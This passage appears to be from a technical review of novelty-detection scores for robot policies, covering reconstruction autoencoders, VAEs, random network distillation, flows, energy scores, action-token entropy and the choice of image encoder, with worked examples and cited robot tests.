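An *autoencoder* consists of two networks. The first compresses the input *x* into a short code, and the second turns the code back into an image *x̂*. Training adjusts both until *x̂* closely matches *x* for familiar images. The novelty score is the squared error

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²,

often divided by the number of pixels. The code has to be much shorter than the image, because a network with enough room could copy its input unchanged, and then every frame would score about zero.

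*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested on 10,001 images, one of which shows a shoe. The shoe has the largest reconstruction error, 0.062, but that number means little until it is compared with the errors of ordinary digits. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, warns against reading such an error as a calibrated probability that the input is abnormal.

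On a robot, pixel error has the same drawback as comparing raw frames. If the model reconstructs a crease in a towel two pixels too far to the left, that counts as error, even though nothing about the towel is unusual.

### Rebuilding features

An autoencoder can also compress a feature vector *z* and rebuild it as *ẑ*, with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² as the score. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, used this early on with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that learns outdoors which ground it can cross. A person first steers the robot for a few minutes. The system divides each camera image into 100 patches and computes a vector of 90 numbers for each with DINO, an image network trained without labels. A small autoencoder then learns to rebuild the vectors of only those patches the robot has walked over, so a low error means that a patch resembles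 that ground.

Frey and colleagues convert the error *L* into a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *L* is below the mean error μ of the crossed patches, *c* is 1. Otherwise,

*c* = exp(−(*L* − μ)² / (2*k*²σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of those errors and *k* sets the tolerance. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which confidence would grow with the error.) A patch whose error lies three standard deviations above the mean gets a confidence of 0.32 with *k* = 2 and 0.61 with *k* = 3.

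A second network predicts how easily the robot can cross each patch. Its training treats unvisited patches as impassable, but gives little weight to those with high confidence, since they look like crossed ground. In an offline test on 113 images recorded by an ANYmal in grassland, this network classified 63.6% of pixels correctly without the confidence score. The confidence score alone, which comes from reconstruction error, reached 77.6%, and the full system reached 78.2%, so at that site the second network added only 0.6 percentage points.

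The full system also ran on the robot, which reached all eight of its goals in a wood. In *Wild Visual Navigation*, Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024) also describe three runs along a park footpath. In two of them, of 0.55 and 1.4 kilometres, *k* was 2 and the robot mostly kept to the path. For the other run, they raised *k* to 3 and the permitted false-positive rate from 0.15 to 0.3. The robot then strayed onto muddy patches that looked like the path, and the operator had to correct it. Because both settings changed at once, the run doesn't show which one caused the error.

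### Novel inputs that are easy to rebuild

The toy training set from the previous section, with points at (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), shows how an autoencoder can miss novel inputs. If the code is a single number and the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder keeps the horizontal coordinate and rebuilds every point at height 0.

| Point | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
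|---|---|---|
| Training point (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) | 9 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (100, 0), far outside the data | (100, 0) | 0 |

The last two points score better than the training data. The Mahalanobis distance also does not flag (0, 0) as novel, but it places (100, 0) more than 33 standard deviations from the mean.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that every linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds any point on the line or plane that its code describes, however far that point is from the data. Nonlinear networks can do something similar. Most of them consist of units whose output is zero below some input level and rises in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, and the whole network then behaves linearly.

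Bouman and Heskes also found examples with images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded a point outside the region that the digits' codes occupied. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. With a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits, the counterpart of (0, 0) in the toy example, had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the normal digits.

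Bouman and Heskes had to search for these images, and a robot might never encounter anything like them. But the problem is hard to rule out, because whether it appeared depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and even the training epoch. An autoencoder may do well on every test its engineers think of and still rebuild some abnormal inputs well. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained network for such inputs before anyone relies on it.

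*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds a second check, the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the training codes. In the toy example, this catches (100, 0), whose code is far from the training codes, but not (0, 0), whose code is exactly their mean.

Shortening the code limits what the network can rebuild, but a code that is too short can leave out normal data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) attributes missed anomalies to a learned range that is too broad, and describes an opposite failure in which the network loses directions that only some parts of the normal data use. If the code has no room for a brief grasp that occurs once in every demonstration, each normal grasp triggers an alarm.

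### Plain scenes and variational autoencoders

Reconstruction error also depends on how much detail a scene contains. A short code can describe a blank wall but not the position of every stone on a gravel path, so a wall half a metre in front of the robot may have a lower error than a safe gravel path.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) offers a way to score the frame without using the rebuilt image. Its first network outputs a mean *m*ᵢ and a standard deviation *s*ᵢ for each number in the code, and the second network rebuilds the image from a random sample of that distribution. During training, a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the distribution close to a standard Gaussian:

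KL = ½ Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ² + *s*ᵢ² − 1 − ln *s*ᵢ²).

A number in a VAE's code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL divergence penalty, while one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 adds 4.5. After training, either the reconstruction error or the KL divergence can be the novelty score. A VAE can also work on features. O'Mahoney and Havoutis ran one on SigLIP features, and it came close to their nearest-neighbour score.

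*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) compared the two VAE scores with a plain autoencoder and several other detectors, for robots that navigate by camera. The training data came from 30 hours of remote-controlled driving along paths. The test set contained 180 ten-second recordings from three real cameras, made in places that the training data did not cover. In half of the recordings, at the eighth second, the image went black, the path was blocked, or an obstacle suddenly appeared close to the robot. A detector succeeded if it flagged any frame from that moment on. The test was offline, so no robot acted on the alarms.

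Reconstruction error had trouble with blocked paths that had few visual features, as the blank wall example would suggest. The VAE's reconstruction error also responded to fine detail anywhere in the image, which caused false alarms. The KL score detected failures better, although it came from the same VAE. Wang and colleagues suggest that a compressed code is less noisy than a reconstructed image.

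The KL score is still unrelated to the robot's task. When Wang and colleagues traced it back to image regions, it sometimes highlighted the floor's texture. In the same scene, their own method, also called InFeR, highlighted a closed door. InFeR retrains the policy with a KL penalty on its internal code, and the second network outputs actions instead of an image. Training therefore favours codes that keep the information needed for steering and drop the rest.

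One version of InFeR, built on a policy with memory of earlier frames, detected failures best in the offline comparison. After retraining, success stayed at 90% on one ordinary navigation task and fell from 90% to 80% on another.

Wang and colleagues tested InFeR live on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with 20 trials for each type of failure. InFeR flagged every trial with a black image, a dead end or a trap that the robot could back out of, and 18 of 20 with a sudden obstacle. It also used the traced image regions to choose which way to turn. The robot recovered from 17 of the 18 obstacles it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose its recovery moves at random. Every trial contained a failure, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these results. Wang and colleagues ran only InFeR live, so the trials also don't show how well reconstruction error works on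 a moving robot.

### Training a network to leave objects out

For a robot that always works in the same place, engineers can train the network explicitly not to rebuild foreign objects. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, did this for NICOL, a humanoid upper body that sits at a table and has a camera in each eye. Their detector, AnomNOVIC, uses a *masked autoencoder*, which has to fill in parts of the image that are hidden during training. The masking discourages it from copying small details. They hid at most 30% of each image, and nothing in the last fifth of training.

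The training data were 7,500 pictures of the empty table with different lighting, backgrounds and arm positions. The software pasted between 2 and 25 images of objects into each picture, while the target image remained the empty table, so the network learned to erase the objects. When a real object appears, the rebuilt image shows bare table in its place, and the difference between the input and the rebuilt image marks the object's position. The network also outputs a separate map of predicted foreign-object locations.

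Reconstruction error tends to miss grey and white objects, presumably because their colour is close to the table's, but the separate map detects them well. The map tends to merge neighbouring objects, which the reconstruction error can keep apart. AnomNOVIC combines both outputs to draw a box around each object.

Allgeuer and colleagues tested AnomNOVIC on 585 images from the robot's own cameras, showing 28 objects in changing arrangements. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and draws few false boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. AnomNOVIC scored 88.2% on these images and 84.4% on a second set, where the detector had to ignore certain known objects that belonged to the normal workspace.

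This is good evidence that reconstruction can locate unfamiliar objects on a real robot's table, but it doesn't show that the alarms would be useful during a task. The robot did nothing in the test, and AnomNOVIC reports every foreign object, whether or not it is in the way. It would also report the towel on a towel-folding table unless the training images included towels in every state of folding. Small objects are also difficult because the network works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so an object 30 pixels wide in the original camera image shrinks to about four pixels.

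### Weighting the error

A plain squared error treats every direction of the feature space alike, although a network usually rebuilds some directions much more precisely than others. Let *r* = *z* − *ẑ* be the *residual*, the part of the feature vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose that for familiar frames the residual has two uncorrelated components, with variances 4 and 0.01. With the weighting of the Mahalanobis distance, two residuals compare as follows:

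| Residual | Plain length | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | √(2²/4) = 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | √(0.5²/0.01) = 5 |

By plain length, the first residual looks four times as bad as the second, but the second is far more unusual for familiar frames.

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) apply this to image features in *MaRS* (Mahalanobis Residual Scoring). They run each image through a general-purpose network, train a small autoencoder on the resulting vectors, and estimate the covariance matrix of the residuals on familiar data. The score is the squared weighted distance. The method requires no class labels, which suits robot video.

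Di Salvo and colleagues tested the score only on medical images (microscope pictures of cells, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions). The novel images came from other devices, other age groups or other kinds of disease. Averaged over five tests, the weighted score had an AUROC of 0.860 and an FPR95 of 42.7%, compared with 0.816 and 50.7% for the plain length of the residual. On the skin lesions, the plain length had an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance, and weighting raised it only to 0.592.

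The improvement came from directions that the autoencoder normally rebuilds well. In one of the cell datasets, fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the residual variance. The other directions add little to the residual's plain length, but novel images deviated 1.64 times as much in them, relative to ordinary variation, as in the high-variance directions.

Weighting seems to matter more than the autoencoder. A normalised Mahalanobis distance, computed directly on the features with class labels, reached an average AUROC of 0.853. Even an unweighted residual from principal component analysis reached 0.850, well above the score for the autoencoder's plain residual.

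*Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders* (2018) had already tried a Mahalanobis distance on residuals from face images, using a separate variance for each feature and ignoring correlations between features. Its main score was simpler. It took the largest residual of any image patch, because anomalies tend to be local. That score would also suit a pair of scissors on a towel, which affects only a few patches.

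On a robot, the weighted residual would, like the Mahalanobis distance, be too sensitive to harmless changes that the training frames hardly covered, such as new lighting. Because the autoencoder is trained to minimize residuals on the training frames, variances estimated from those frames may be too low for new ones. Estimating the variances from a separate recording of normal operation would be safer.

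### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) also uses prediction error as the score, but the network has no image or feature vector to rebuild. Engineers create a *target* network *g* with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network, the *predictor* *f*, to give the same output as the target on data from successful runs. The score for a new observation *o* is the remaining difference,

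*s*(*o*) = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, and the predictor can learn to match them well only where it has seen data. A blank wall isn't inherently easier to predict than any other frame, because its target vector is just as arbitrary.

The score still depends on the predictor failing to match the target on novel input. If both networks were linear, a modest number of varied training examples would determine the target, and the predictor would match it everywhere. The target therefore has to be complicated enough that agreement on familiar frames doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones, yet simple enough for the predictor to learn. Römer and colleagues make the predictor slightly larger than the target to help it learn.

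They also put the policy's trained encoder, with frozen weights, at the front of both networks, so a small set of successful rollouts is enough to train the predictor. A single odd frame is often harmless, so they sum the scores over a short window of recent time steps and compare the total with a threshold. Xu and colleagues feed the planned actions into RND along with the observation, so their version can also respond to an unusual action in a familiar scene.

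### Flows and logpZO

A *normalizing flow* is a network that turns complicated data into simple Gaussian noise by a reversible transformation. In the continuous version, each observation *o* moves through the feature space from time 0 to time 1 with a velocity *v* that the network specifies, and ends as a noise vector *u*. The probability density of the observation follows from that of the noise:

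log *p*(*o*) = log *p*(*u*) + ∫₀¹ ∇·*v* d*s*.

The integral runs along the path from *o* to *u*. The divergence ∇·*v* measures how strongly the flow expands or compresses the space around the moving point. The formula includes it because compression puts the same probability into a smaller volume.

The divergence is the sum of one derivative for each dimension, and it has to be computed at every step of the path. In Xu and colleagues' towel-folding task, an observation consists of 4,176 numbers, so each step involves 4,176 derivatives. They consider the integral hard to estimate in so many dimensions and propose a score, *logpZO*, that leaves it out. Since the noise is Gaussian, log *p*(*u*) is a constant minus ‖*u*‖²/2, and the score is simply

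*s*(*o*) = ‖*u*‖².

If the training features were exactly Gaussian, an ideal flow would subtract their mean and divide by the standard deviation along each uncorrelated direction. The score would then equal the squared Mahalanobis distance. For example, in one dimension with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an observation of 16 would become *u* = (16 − 10)/2 = 3 and score 3² = 9. The integral missing from the score would be the same for every observation, so leaving it out would not change their ranking.

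Omitting the divergence integral can cause large errors when the training data has several clusters. In the toy training set, each point has a mirror image on the other side of (0, 0). An ideal flow preserves that symmetry, so it maps (0, 0) to itself, and logpZO gives the empty middle between the clusters the best possible score. The full density would be very low there, because the flow compresses the whole gap into a thin region of the noise space and the divergence integral accounts for that compression.

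Xu and colleagues simplify further by replacing the path with a single step. During training, they pair an observation *o* with random noise *u*, pick a point on the straight line between them, and train the network to output the direction *u* − *o*. For a new observation, they estimate the noise as *o* + *v*(*o*, 0), where *v*(*o*, 0) is the velocity the network predicts at the start of the line. They say this estimate should look like Gaussian noise if the observation is familiar.

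If noise and observations are paired at random, as is usual, the network's only input at the start of the line, *o*, carries no information about the noise paired with it. The best prediction is therefore −*o*, the average noise (zero) minus *o*. A perfectly trained network would estimate the noise as zero for every familiar observation, and a large score would mean that the network had failed to output −*o*. On this reading, the one-step logpZO is closer to RND than to a density, since both measure a network's error on a task it was trained to do only on familiar data.

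In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, logpZO and RND were still the two most accurate of the nine scores compared, and computing logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per time step. In Wang and colleagues' offline comparison, a flow that did estimate the density of the observations detected failures less well than the VAE's KL score.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the observations combined image features with the robot's state, and the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. This is a practical problem for a monitor meant to judge camera frames. A high score may mean only that the gripper closed at an unusual moment, and a strange object on the table may hardly change the score.

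## Can the energy score be used when a robot policy has no classes?

The energy score is computed from a classifier's class outputs, and most robot policies have no classes. Engineers can compute it from another network that processes the same frame, such as an object detector, but the score then measures how well the frame fits that network's classes, not how closely the frame resembles the policy's training data. Nobody appears to have published a test of an energy score on video from a real robot running a learned policy.

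### From logits to energy

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂, … into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An older novelty test uses the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Liu and colleagues use the sum itself:

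*E*(*x*) = −log(exp *f*₁ + exp *f*₂ + …).

The full formula has an adjustable temperature, set to 1 here. Unfamiliar images should have higher energy. Many papers report −*E* instead, so a high "energy score" in those papers means the image is familiar.

Suppose that a classifier knows three objects: towel, sponge and cup. With invented logits, the two scores compare as follows.

| Frame | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
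|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, usual light | (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| Same towel, dimmed light | (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.07 |
| Unknown object | (2, 2, 2) | 0.333 | −3.10 |

Dimming the light doesn't change the predicted class, but it moves the energy 80% of the way to the unknown object's value. The largest probability moves only 9% of the way. An energy threshold of −5 would flag both the dimmed towel and the unknown object. *ImageNet-OOD* found this kind of sensitivity to covariate shift in real photographs.

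The scores differ because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 3. The two scores are related by

log(largest probability) = *E* + largest logit.

The energy score can help when a classifier is overconfident. Liu and colleagues gave a picture of a house number to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's largest probability was 0.99 for this picture and 1.0 for a familiar image, but the energies were further apart, at −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the familiar image.

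The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Familiar images still tend to end up with low energy. A training step that adjusts the logits directly lowers the energy whenever the correct class already has the largest probability. But training applies no such adjustment to novel images, and some of them may have low energy too.

*Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes one way an unfamiliar image can get a low energy. A classifier often relies on a few large weights, and an unfamiliar image that triggers them produces a large logit, which lowers the energy. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, capping each weight's contribution during training raised the energy score's AUROC on a set of similar but novel images from 0.876 to 0.916.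 On a larger benchmark, capping made no difference for similar novel images.

The energy score doesn't always beat the older score, the largest probability. In Liu and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10, energy reduced the average FPR95, here the share of novel images missed, from 51.0% to 33.0%. But in the OpenOOD results that Xu and Yang list, energy did worse on novel images similar to the training images, with an FPR95 of 61.3% compared with 48.2% for the largest probability, although the AUROCs were almost equal.

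### Applying the formula to actions

A typical policy for a robot arm might output seven numbers: three for the movement of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Together these describe a single action, whereas logits are scores for competing classes. If the seven numbers were put into the energy formula, a fast movement in a positive direction would get a lower energy than a slow one, whatever the camera showed.

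Some policies output a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for each component. Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, derive an energy for this case. They define the energy of an action as half its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean action, and they integrate over all actions instead of summing over classes. Apart from a constant, the result is

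*E* = −(log σ₁ + log σ₂ + …).

A state in which the policy allows a wide range of actions therefore counts as familiar. This result depends on how we define an action's energy. Defining it as the negative log of the action's probability density would describe the same policy, but the integral would always be 1 and every state would have an energy of 0.

Deng and colleagues wanted a trained policy to advise another that was still learning, but only in familiar situations. On a simulated robot arm, their energy score separated states of the familiar task from those of an unfamiliar one. But familiar states in a button-pressing task had higher energy than those in a window-opening task, because pressing a button allows less variation. For a towel-folding robot, the score could rate the precise moment of gripping a corner as less familiar than moving the arm through empty air.

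They also tested the ordinary energy formula on policies that choose from a short list of actions. In a simulated kitchen, they changed both the recipes and the available ingredients. Nearly every state then scored as unfamiliar, even those with a recipe the policy knew, and they had to loosen the threshold to get any advice. Their theoretical link between energy and familiarity also assumes the policy learned from its own trial and error, so it doesn't automatically apply to policies trained on demonstrations.

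### Borrowing classes from an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and outputs class logits for each box. A monitor could compute an energy for each box and use the highest as the score for the frame. It could also compute an energy for each pixel from the output of a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel.

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) describes a detector called ORE, which fits one curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects. It labels a box "unknown" if the box's energy has a higher probability density under the second curve. Fitting that curve requires labelled examples of unknown objects, which a robot's engineers may not have.

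Energy scores can also fail to separate objects from background. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) reports that some boxes containing no object have energies indistinguishable from those of real objects, and adds a training penalty to separate them. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) finds that earlier energy-based detectors confuse unknown objects with background and mistake parts of known objects for unknown ones. On a table with a towel, such a detector could raise an alarm over a loose corner of the towel. These detectors also compute energy only for boxes, so an unknown object that gets no box gets no score.

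Even with a perfect detector, the energy score would measure novelty relative to the detector's training photographs, but a policy monitor needs to measure it relative to the robot's demonstrations. The photographs may include towels of every colour, so a green towel would have low energy although the robot in Xu and colleagues' study typically failed with one. Conversely, a holder that stood on the table in every demonstration could have high energy in every frame if the detector has no class for it.

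### Comparing the frame with a list of names

CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and text to comparable feature vectors, lets engineers define classes by writing down names. They encode phrases such as "a photo of a towel" and compute the cosine similarity *s*ⱼ between the frame and each phrase. Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ turns them into logits. *Maximum concept matching* (MCM) takes the largest softmax probability, *p*, and the energy is

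*E*₀ = −log(exp(*s*₁/τ) + exp(*s*₂/τ) + …).

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, propose a third score. They set the highest similarity to zero, recompute the energy and measure how much it rises. A large rise means that the frame depended heavily on its best match, which they take as a sign of familiarity. In the simplest version, the rise works out as

ΔEnergy = −log(1 − *p* + exp *E*₀).

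The last term is usually tiny at a low temperature, so ΔEnergy ranks frames almost exactly as MCM does. The rankings can differ at a high temperature, where the term is large enough to affect them.

The choice of names can reverse the result. Suppose that the list is "towel", "cloth" and "rag", with τ = 0.1 and invented similarities.

| Frame | Similarities | Energy | MCM | ΔEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
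| Folded towel | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29 | −4.03 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Roll of paper towels | 0.29, 0.15, 0.15 | −3.30 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

MCM and ΔEnergy both rank the paper towels as more familiar than the real towel, because the real towel matches all three names and the probability is split among them. Plain energy ranks the two correctly here, but it falls whenever someone adds a name to the list, so the threshold has to change too.

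According to one of Zhu and colleagues' theorems, a familiar image has a higher ΔEnergy than a novel one if the familiar image's highest similarity is greater. The towel in the example meets that condition but still scores lower, so the theorem needs a further assumption.

Zhu and colleagues tested ΔEnergy only on image-classification benchmarks, where each photograph has a single class label. A robot's frame usually shows several objects, and a pair of scissors on a towel might barely reduce the frame's similarity to "a photo of a towel". A list of names also doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the right corner.

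### Using the logits of action tokens

Some vision-language-action models do have logits. OpenVLA, an open-source example, divides the range of each action component into bins and represents each bin by a token. It then generates an action one token at a time, with a softmax over the possible tokens at each step.

Researchers have mostly scored these probabilities with methods from language model research. *SAFE* (2025) uses the negative log-probability of the chosen tokens and the entropy of each token's distribution, and takes the average or maximum over the tokens in an action. The entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens share it equally.

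High entropy can have harmless causes. If the arm can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the probability may split between two movements even in a familiar scene. It may also split between neighbouring bins that represent almost the same movement. Conversely, entropy may be close to zero when the policy reaches for an object it has never encountered. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) makes the related point that token scores capture uncertainty within the learned policy rather than noise in the environment.

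Averaging can also hide brief uncertainty, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out. If the entropy is 0.2 for 290 steps of a rollout and 3.0 for the ten steps around the grasp, the average is only 0.29. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) computes the scores separately for each action component and also tries a running average. *INSIGHT* (2025) extracts uncertainty features from every token to decide when the robot should ask a person for help.

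In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well token scores detect OpenVLA's failures in the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks, where the policy succeeded 51% of the time. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The "unseen" tasks were not used to fit the detectors.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.514 | 0.521 |
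| Average entropy | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.670 | 0.513 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.758 | 0.639 |

The token scores did no better than guessing. The two distances had an advantage because Park and colleagues gave them examples of failed rollouts as well as successful ones. They also computed the distances on the policy's action features, so the table doesn't compare token scores with image-based novelty scores. Because the test measured failure detection, it doesn't show how the token scores would respond to an unfamiliar object.

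None of these token scores is an energy. Engineers could apply the energy formula to the action-token logits, which would keep the overall logit level that softmax discards. But the classes would be movements, so a low energy would mean that at least one movement had a high logit. It is an open question whether that energy rises when the scene is new.

### The closest tests on real robots

Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, scored the logits of a detector on a flying inspection robot by their probability density under a normalizing flow. They trained the detector only on synthetic images of a valve and a crawler robot, then tried to identify its false detections in real images. They compared this score with softmax, entropy and Mahalanobis scores, among others, but not with energy.

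At low false-alarm rates, the flow caught more of the false detections than the other methods did, but it performed worse than on standard photograph collections, where its AUROC was 0.946 and 0.934. Feng and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images were realistic enough to make the distinction harder. Given this drop, an energy score's benchmark results may not carry over to a robot.

In *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022), Zhou, Yang and colleagues had a robot arm sort known objects into one bin and unknown objects into another. The detector identified an object as unknown by its distance from learned class centres. They left ORE out of their benchmark comparisons because it needs labelled unknowns, and they didn't include it in their comparison on the arm either.

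Park and colleagues also tested on a real arm, but with π0.5. The version they used generates continuous actions by flow matching, so it has no action-token logits to score.

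## Which features should be scored: CLIP, DINOv2 or the policy's own?

No encoder is best for every robot, and the choice of encoder can matter as much as the scoring rule. On photographs, DINOv2 features have separated similar-looking content better than CLIP or SigLIP features. A policy's own encoder is closer to the task, but it learns to ignore only the irrelevant changes that appeared in its training demonstrations. In a simulated robot test, scores based on features from CLIP, an ordinary image classifier and a policy's encoder all raised false alarms on every successful rollout with a box of unfamiliar size.

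### What each encoder learned

CLIP was trained on batches of *N* images and their *N* captions. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every caption and adjusts the encoders so that each image matches its own caption best. SigLIP replaces this choice among *N* captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the *N*² pairs. Both methods require the image features to keep only what distinguishes one caption from another. For "a towel on a table", the features need to record the towel and perhaps its colour, but probably not the two-centimetre gap between the gripper and the towel's corner.

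DINOv2 learned from images alone. A student network receives cropped and partly masked versions of a picture and learns to match the output of a slowly changing teacher network, which receives unmasked crops. It has to match the teacher on both the whole image and each hidden patch, so the features must carry local detail. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why DINOv2 separates similar categories better than CLIP, whose training captions describe only the whole image. But DINOv2's training also varies the colour and sharpness of the crops, which discourages the features from depending on either. A green towel may therefore stand out less in the features than in the pixels.

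A policy's own encoder learns from the demonstrated actions, so it keeps whatever helps predict them. That includes the position of the towel's corner, but also accidental cues, such as a shadow that always appears just before the grasp. Many vision-language-action models start from a pretrained encoder like SigLIP and fine-tune it on robot data, so their features reflect both kinds of training. The choice of layer also matters. In O'Mahoney and Havoutis's tests, a policy's fine-tuned SigLIP features predicted failure far better than the image tokens from its language model.

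### One vector per frame or one per patch

CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 commonly use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and outputs a feature vector for each. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 vectors. Many monitors score only one vector per frame, either the average of the patch vectors or a summary vector that the network computes alongside them.

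Averaging can hide a small object. Suppose a pair of scissors near the gripper covers four patches and changes each patch's feature vector by 1, while a dimmer lamp changes all 256 vectors by 0.05. If all the changes within each case point in the same direction, the two cases compare as follows.

| Change | Patches affected | Change in the average | Largest change in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors near the gripper | 4 | 0.016 | 1 |
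| Dimmer lamp | 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A score based on the patch average responds three times as strongly to the lamp as to the scissors, while one based on the most unusual patch responds 20 times as strongly to the scissors as to the lamp. The summary vector isn't a plain average, so it could preserve information about the scissors, but its training does little to preserve it if a caption would leave them out.

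The closest measurement on robots concerns control. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of policy on the features of each of 20 encoders, using simulated two-armed robots with cameras on their bodies. Replacing each view's patch features with their average and retraining the policy cut success on 12 kitchen tasks from 32.3% to 9.9% with DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with its successor, DINOv3. Averaging evidently removed much of the detail the policy needed, and a novelty score computed from the same average can't recover it.

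However, scoring patches takes more memory and can produce more false alarms. Fifty demonstrations of 300 frames contain 3.84 million patch vectors, which take up about 11.8 gigabytes at 768 numbers each. Any of the 256 patches in a frame can trigger a false alarm. If one ordinary patch in a thousand crossed the threshold independently, about 23% of ordinary frames would contain at least one. Engineers therefore need to set the threshold based on the highest patch score in each frame. They could also score only the patches around the gripper, since the robot can calculate where its gripper appears in the image.

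### How much the network matters

Janiak and colleagues measured how well the Mahalanobis distance works on features from 22 pretrained image networks. They used ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and five other collections as the novel images. The table gives the average FPR95 for some of the networks. FPR95 here is most likely the share of novel images missed, because the underlying score is a confidence that is high for familiar images. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 categories.

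| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, trained on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 25.3% | 26.9% | 34.3% |
| Large CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 29.7% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 41.4% | 40.2% |
| Smaller CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 40.2% | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% | 55.0% |

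These networks include the best and worst of the 22 under the plain Mahalanobis distance, and those two are 31 percentage points apart. Rescaling the feature vectors with a predicted exponent lowered the average over 15 of the networks by only four points, from 41.5% to 37.5%. The relative distance improves EVA02's result but worsens DINOv2's, so engineers need to choose the encoder and the distance together. The table doesn't show whether DINOv2 beats the version of CLIP that roboticists usually use, because every CLIP network in the study had been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

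Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of FPR95. DINOv2 and another version of EVA02 classified 83.0% and 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly, yet their FPR95 values were 33.8% and 53.4%. FPR95 varied even more with the kind of novelty than with the network. With DINOv2, it was 1.4% on nature photographs from iNaturalist but 77.3% on SSB-Hard, whose categories resemble the familiar ones.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the familiar features that predict these results. One is *local intrinsic dimensionality*, which estimates how many directions the data spread in around a given point. If *r*ⱼ is the distance to the *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from *k* neighbours is

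LID = −1 / [(1/*k*) Σⱼ ln(*r*ⱼ/*r*ₖ)].

The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 2.9 when a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5 and 1, and 19 when they are at distances 0.9 and 1. The second estimate is higher because in a space with many dimensions, the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the next ones.

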